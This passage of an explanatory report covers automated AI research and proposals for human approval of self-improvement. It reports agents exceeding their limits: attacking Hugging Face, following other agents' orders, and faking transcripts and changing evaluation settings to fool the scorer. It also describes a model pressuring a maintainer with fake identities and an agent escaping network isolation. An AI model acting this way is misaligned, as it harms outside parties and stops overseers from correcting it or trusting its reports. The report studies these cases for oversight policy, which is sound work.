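The same steps also work in reverse. If the median answer of 4 times in the March survey was right, and experimental compute didn't accelerate, software progress became twice as fast (√4 = 2). With compute and software contributing equally, overall progress became 1.5 times as fast. Individual researchers can therefore gain a lot while the company as a whole speeds up fairly modestly.

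Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion, is more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power holds back progress, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

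### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR also tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months, and that METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) added much longer tasks and found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

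A model with a 16-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for 16 hours. The trend also can't show why models are improving, because time horizons would lengthen in the same way whether the cause was AI assistance, more chips or better ideas from people.

The same report found a weakness that bears more directly on who should set the target. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit how companies train models, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

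An AI that improved itself without a human target would constantly have to design evaluations. The test suggests that models are much better at pursuing targets than at setting them. But it is only one test, and METR's staff may have set a standard that many human proposals would also fail.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic changed its public position on automated research several times between August and November 2026. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI-driven research doubles, or will foreseeably double, the rate of progress. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased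 "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not broadly slowing development.

According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR used the report's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gave little sense of how close the number was. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

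The next changes appeared in the documents for Anthropic's public share offering, beginning with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company can face lawsuits if such a filing misleads investors, so it has a strong reason to disclose a risk like this one.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | The model is well below its human researchers, and the acceleration is in line with current trends |
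| 26 October | Original filing | It may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build |

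METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the two amendments. The next day, Cotra argued that the observed pace alone showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Zinner explains that the last two documents in the table can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still objects to the system card's conclusion because METR had just estimated that the pace had nearly doubled.

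Relying on expectations avoids the delay in benchmark evidence, but nobody outside the company can check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models.

Little seems to have changed in practice so far. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy doesn't require a halt at this threshold, and the company had already started some of the security work it planned for this point. The most important consequence may come later, because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply to a company that has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold.

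### Missing data from other companies

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published comparable figures by early December 2026. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny, but they tested how well the company monitors its AI agents, not how much those agents speed up research. Google DeepMind's clearest figure is still the 1% cut in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve, which covers one improvement rather than the company's whole research effort.

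Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which may not be typical. OpenAI's earlier acceleration suggests that developers can speed up at different times for different reasons. To know whether AI research as a whole was accelerating, a regulator would need each company's figures on research compute, staff and the scores of unreleased models, measured in the same way.

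## Incidents in which agents overstepped a set task, and the pauses that followed

Setting an AI agent a task does not reliably keep it within bounds. In two security tests in July 2026, agents given narrow tasks by humans attacked people and organizations unconnected to the tests. Neither case was self-improvement, since the agents weren't changing their own weights or building successors. But both are evidence on whether a target restrains how an AI pursues it and whether the AI does not tamper with the evaluation. Task-anchored improvement is safer than open-ended improvement only if both conditions hold.

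### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, found that the instructions required each agent to use one specified weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail.

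OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of these agents probably couldn't complete their tasks in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

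Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed the scorer would also check how they got the string. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked was a stronger motive than stealing answers.

OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the string, so the agents could have submitted it on the first day and received full marks. Their mistaken belief about the scoring led to something much worse than ordinary cheating, which OpenAI could not have predicted from the real scoring rule alone.

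### Tasks that came from other agents

The agents generally recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

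By then, many agents had stopped working on their own tasks. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments because the results would help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

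People had set every agent's original task, but within days other agents were assigning much of the work through messages. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have taken these messages for legitimate instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. If this is the explanation, a target set by people is secure only to the extent that the agent can tell who is allowed to change it.

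### Tampering with the evaluation

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, and those the investigators found were all small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Satter and Seetharaman reported that the tampering did not affect the records reviewed by OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI found "little evidence" of attempts to fool human reviewers, but didn't answer when asked whether there had been any.

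On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands there, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This is more worrying for self-improvement than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that can change the evaluation can also change what a self-improvement loop counts as an improvement, even if the loop officially still has a human-set target.

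Training may have made this behavior more likely. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and the run then reinforced it. A self-improvement loop that rewarded successful cheats could have the same effect on each new generation, though this run did not involve an AI improving itself.

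The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards for the evaluation. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, so the setup around a task can matter far more than the task itself.

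### The UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents a similar task, to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
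| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left. The rate of 9 in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere.

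AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

In August, AISI wasn't sure whether the model had known its targets were real. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

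OpenAI's agents broke an explicit limit on their methods, while AISI's agents had no such limit. In both cases, the difficulty of the task and the agents' persistence seem to explain much of what went wrong. An AI free to choose its own goals might have dropped an impossible task, so these cases don't show that open-ended improvement would have gone worse. However, the investigators could tell that the agents had overstepped partly because they could compare the agents' actions with a task that people had set.

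Such behavior may still be rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for possible internet access, and found the four incidents it already knew about but no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

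OpenAI could have stopped its agents well before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

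| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff let the ExploitGym run continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised system offline, then restarts security evaluations |
| 19–20 July | It stops ExploitGym and blocks further runs |
| 23–29 July | It shuts down the family of models behind the attack |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
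| Late September | It pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 23 October | It announces that frontier training has resumed |

Stopping the models also took more than one attempt. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the model family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Agents had also left material that remained after their runs ended. Some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's own computers on 19 July came from a different model and reused what earlier agents had left on those computers.

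OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight from the incident.

### Whether OpenAI had crossed its own limit

Critics argued that OpenAI's policy already required it to halt. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the internal model met the Preparedness Framework's Critical standard for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that, on a plain reading, it did, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. A model may have to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it was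 unclear whether the ones in this attack qualified. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI didn't answer directly and said it was conducting a thorough review. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, which is below Critical. It also said that Astra, which OpenAI could not rule out had reached the Critical level, had played no part in the attack. But OpenAI gave no separate rating for the internal research model that was the main attacker.

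In February, OpenAI had argued that certain safeguards against misalignment applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The agents in July had worked alone for days, so Johnson also asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not extended its strongest protections to all internal evaluations, though it did not say that this broke its policy.

OpenAI stopped training and running the internal model on 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared. The critics therefore got a halt even though the model had not been labelled Critical. The label still matters because it would have tied any restart to a stated standard of safeguards.

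### The August pause and its costs

The August pause was partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study the models' behavior. Many Astra workloads also remained paused.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior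 that might require such a pause. Its model took 17 of the 19 actions in the UK test, but that test ran without the usual security filters.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them. It said the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, though this varies a lot between workloads.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the agents could continue for an hour even if everything goes to plan. That would probably be fast enough to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single foothold to control over several groups of servers. But Karpathy's loop would run about twelve experiments in that hour, so its script could change several times before anyone stepped in.

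### A second pause and the restart

The August safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch for shutting the model down also failed.

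OpenAI stopped that run and, within a week, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company was also reviewing cases from the summer in which agents had gone beyond simple research tasks. In one, agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to.

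On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. Finding these flaws is good evidence that the testing was serious, but it doesn't rule out other gaps.

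It is unclear whether the largest planned run has started. OpenAI announced the restart of frontier training but doesn't appear to have said anything specific about that run. In August, it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before starting it. Containment tests don't provide that evidence, because a well-contained model could still cheat on its training tasks.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop valuable work for weeks, at considerable cost, without a court or regulator forcing it to. It limited work on Astra before that model had caused any known incident, but it stopped work more broadly in September only after an agent had escaped. The company decided for itself when it had enough evidence to restart, and it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

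## Proposals to require human approval

An international group of scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made this a general rule, and the main AI laws don't require it. Most newer proposals would instead limit how fast or how far AI may advance, or have companies disclose more about their work. An approval rule looks workable for a few large decisions, such as whether to train the next model, but not for every change an AI makes.

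### The red line from Beijing

Scientists, including winners of computing's Turing Award, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They said that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". They called this limit a red line, meaning that crossing it should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

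*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the statement both with and without the words "and assistance". If a system needs only approval, someone could approve an automated loop once and let it run for a week. If it also needs assistance, people have to take part in the work, which would rule out fully automated self-improvement even if everyone agreed to it.

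Neither version of the approval requirement depends on who chose the target, but the timing of the approval affects who chooses it, because if a person sees only the finished change, the AI has already chosen the target.

It is also unclear how big a change has to be before it needs approval. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave the example of a compiler optimization, a routine way of making a program run faster. Almost nobody would want a committee to approve each one.

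### Four safeguards instead of a sign-off

Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and colleagues wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what would make human approval meaningful, and they recommend four safeguards instead of designing an approval procedure.

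Developers should have the first two in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering:

1. People should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its systems and makes sure they are safe, even when AI does most of this work. Developers should check training data and experimental code for sabotage. They should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.
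2. The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorized training run. It should have a plan for restricting those agents and, if necessary, shutting them down.

The other two should be in place by the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities:

3. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only the company uses.
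4. Developers should protect their critical software against theft by well-funded attackers, by their own employees and by the AI systems themselves.

The workshop's definition of the first threshold is unusually concrete. A company has reached it if doing without AI agents would cost more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If AI makes the staff *u* times as productive, removing it costs the company a share of its output equal to

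1 − 1/*u*

Laying off half the staff cuts output by roughly half, so the company crosses the threshold when *u* is greater than about 2. The median answer in Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026 was 4, which would mean a 75% loss of output. Even if the staff greatly overestimated the benefit, Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. Clymer and colleagues thought most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started when their paper appeared in 2025 would not be ready before 2027.

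The second threshold is much higher, and they think AI may never reach it. Agents would have to be able, within about a year, to improve themselves or other systems enough that those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

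Both thresholds are meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on goals, and crossing one doesn't oblige anyone to act. An AI could choose its own targets under these recommendations, as long as people understood the safety-critical parts of its work. The recommendations are therefore easier for companies to accept than the Beijing red line, but much weaker.

### Which set-ups need approval

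An approval rule could apply only to the riskiest configurations. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, aims to identify risk thresholds and plan how to monitor self-modifying systems and escalate concerns about them. The institute sees broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the same project, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

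Past experiments and incidents suggest that the level of human control should depend on what an agent can change. Karpathy's agent is allowed to change only one script, so a single approval at launch is probably enough. An agent that writes its successor's training data needs closer control, because its choices can persist in the new model. An agent that can also rewrite the tests needs the closest control, because nobody could trust the scores it reports. If it also picks its own target, a person should at least approve the target.

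Anthropic seems to be considering human approval for some research decisions. It raises the possibility in the filing for its public share offering, where it also says it does not expect that letting AI build its successors fully autonomously would be safe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

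These positions are compatible if Anthropic automates nearly all of the work and leaves a few key decisions to people. It would then have a strong commercial reason to keep those decisions few and quick. "Some research decisions" could mean choosing what to train next, which would give people real control, or something minor.

### Slowing down together

Other proposals would slow AI development as a whole to give people time to understand what is happening. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to pause, and that it would probably slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Fortune (2026) overstated this position when it reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause.

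A pause would require several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same terms and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties before, but they took decades to develop the methods and the trust.

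Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation and describes some voluntary steps. One is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

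Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait per generation is far too short. If AI needs six more generations to go from the start of recursive self-improvement to a critical level, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic could go on using the previous model. If the new model makes this research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, 14 days of work with the old model would take the new one about 9.3 days:

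14 − 14/1.5 ≈ 4.7 days lost

Over six generations, that comes to 28 days. As worded, each wait also ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has approved the model. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a first small step, and two weeks allows at least some testing. It may be most useful because Anthropic has accepted a delay in principle and could extend the wait later.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

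In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as people become more capable and more confident in safety techniques.

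Altman and Brockman's main reason is that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its values were perfect. This is also an argument against relying on approval alone, because people's approval achieves very little if they can't understand the system at all.

Critics worry that a limit that can be raised would not restrain companies much. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, because a company that followed the proposal would have to stop at each limit until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. But it would matter a great deal who judged the safeguards and who could raise the limit.

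A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

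loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as someone guessing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, as saying that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

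In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gives Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. He praises Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's figures and provides Anthropic's own. Kaplan writes that, while so much about alignment is uncertain, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

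The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, gives his examples, which compare OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal capability score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
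| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

First, a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Second, a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training in a way that made the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

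Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable the model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are sensible measures, and the last is close to what people fear about self-improvement, but even METR could estimate it only roughly. None of the four depends on who chose the target, so an AI could set its own goals as long as it stayed below the limits.

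The proposals differ a lot on who has to agree to what:

| Proposal | What may not go ahead freely | Who decides | What happens without a go-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Any AI copying or improving itself | A human, with no further detail | The AI may not proceed |
| Four safeguards | No specific step | Each developer | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic's conditional slowdown | Frontier development, during an agreed pause | Developers together, with verification | Development stays slowed or paused |
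| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model for capability research | Nobody, because the wait simply ends | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Going past the current limit | In Pachocki's version, each company under its own commitment | The company stays below the limit |

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply even to AI that a company uses only internally, as AI policy writer Dean Ball describes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Large developers must document how they assess catastrophic risks from their most powerful models and what, if anything, they do to reduce them. Both laws mention the loss of control over models in internal use, one of the main worries about automated AI research. California also requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal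 use, normally every three months.

Neither law requires a person to approve an AI's changes to itself or its successor. Both mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the companies. The European Union's voluntary code of practice comes a little closer. Companies that sign it commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a form of self-approval, and it covers the model as a whole rather than each step in a self-improvement loop.

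California's SB 53 can make a voluntary promise legally binding, because it requires a company to follow its own published safety policy. If Anthropic's policy required a named person to approve every training run that an AI designs, California could presumably enforce that requirement. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises loosely.

Enforcement also depends on someone checking whether companies comply. Legislators removed audit requirements from early drafts of both laws. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first new model after the disclosure rules took effect, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball takes no side, but sees the public argument as a sign that nobody has the standing to settle such disputes.

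### How much approval slows research

Suppose that one cycle of research takes ten days, of which people spend one day deciding whether to approve the next step. AI then makes the other nine days of work 10 times faster, while the decision still takes a day. The new cycle takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 days, so, as Amdahl's law predicts, the whole process runs

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3 times faster

However fast the AI becomes, the process can never run more than 10 times faster, because the day for approval remains. A rival that skips approval has no such ceiling:

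| AI makes the rest of the work faster by | Overall speed-up with approval | Overall speed-up without approval | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 11 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 111 times | 12 times |

Requiring human approval delays the work only slightly at first. The delay matters more as AI speeds up the rest of the work, so a company will feel the most pressure to drop the rule when its AI is most capable and the rule is most needed. In practice, other limits, such as computing power, would also hold back a rival that didn't require approval.

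The delay also depends on how often people have to approve something. If one decision covers ten cycles instead of one, the average approval time per cycle falls to a tenth of a day, and the process runs 10 times faster rather than 5.3 times. But people then see only every tenth step. Approving every step is impractical when cycles are very short. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each edit in Karpathy's loop would halve its speed and have to work all night.

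Requiring human approval for large steps would add little delay. OpenAI's policy describes a scenario in which a new generation of models arrives every four weeks. If people took three days to decide whether to start each one, the cycle would grow from 28 days to 31, or by about 11%. Three days might be too short for a proper decision, but a company could prepare for the decision while the previous work was still going on.

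AI could also help with the reviewing. Anthropic studied bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them. That is valuable, since experienced engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed the other two-thirds. The bugs were also ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate sabotage. If people worry that a model might sabotage its successor, they can't rely on another copy of the same model alone to approve the work.

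### Approving what nobody understands

Human approval is useful only if the approver is able to recognize a good reason to refuse. The first of the four safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* calls for people who understand the work, not just people who are formally in charge of it. Understanding the work is getting more difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

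One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people might lose their understanding of AI models in stages. They might first lose track of how a model works, and then of its reasoning. Finally, they might not understand even the model's best explanation of what it had done, much as a ten-year-old might not understand an adult's explanation of a modern language model. Anthropic similarly warns that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether alignment is getting better or worse.

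People can make bad decisions when they lack even simple facts. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, requiring one more person to approve restarting security evaluations would probably not have helped, unless that person had known more about what the agents were doing.

A company could test how well its reviewers catch problems by secretly planting flawed changes among the ones the AI proposes. If the reviewers approve 16 out of 20 planted changes, they are catching only a fifth of the flaws that the company already knows how to make, and they would probably do worse against subtle sabotage. A high approval rate in ordinary work is much less informative, because it could mean that the AI's changes are good or that the reviewers have stopped checking them.

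People can also approve something without understanding all of it, if they understand the evidence that it is safe. A hospital, for example, can use a scanner without knowing how every part works. Approving open-ended improvement is harder because the reviewer also has to judge whether the AI picked a good aim.

### Objections to mandatory rules

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues against detailed government standards. Ball agrees that society now relies largely on trusting AI companies and that this trust should not be blind. But Ball doubts that officials could design good standards for work that changes so quickly, and thinks a bad attempt would probably make AI less safe. Better AI may soon change which safeguards are possible and which ones people want.

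This is a good objection to a law that specifies, for example, exactly which tests an AI-designed model must pass. It is weaker against a rule that a named person must approve each new training run, because that leaves the technical judgment to the company. However, a company can easily satisfy such a simple rule with a meaningless signature.

Ball's own proposal would help with that problem. Independent private organizations would check whether AI companies do what their safety policies promise, much as auditors check a company's accounts. Ball estimates that public companies pay auditors less than 0.1% of revenue on average. An insurer could require such checks before covering an AI company, so the checks wouldn't necessarily need a new law. Ball acknowledges that the checkers could become too close to the industry, and that the checks could become a formality or cost too much for new companies.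 He also discloses that he advises two organizations in this field, one of which has given him a small equity stake.

The worry about rivals is harder to answer. An approval rule that binds only careful companies could let careless ones take the lead, and the example above shows how quickly the gap could grow. A rule that binds every company would avoid this, but outsiders would find it hard to check compliance. Inspectors might be able to detect whether a company has paused, because it should be using much less computing power for training, but a company that approves everything without looking may appear no different from one that considers each decision carefully.

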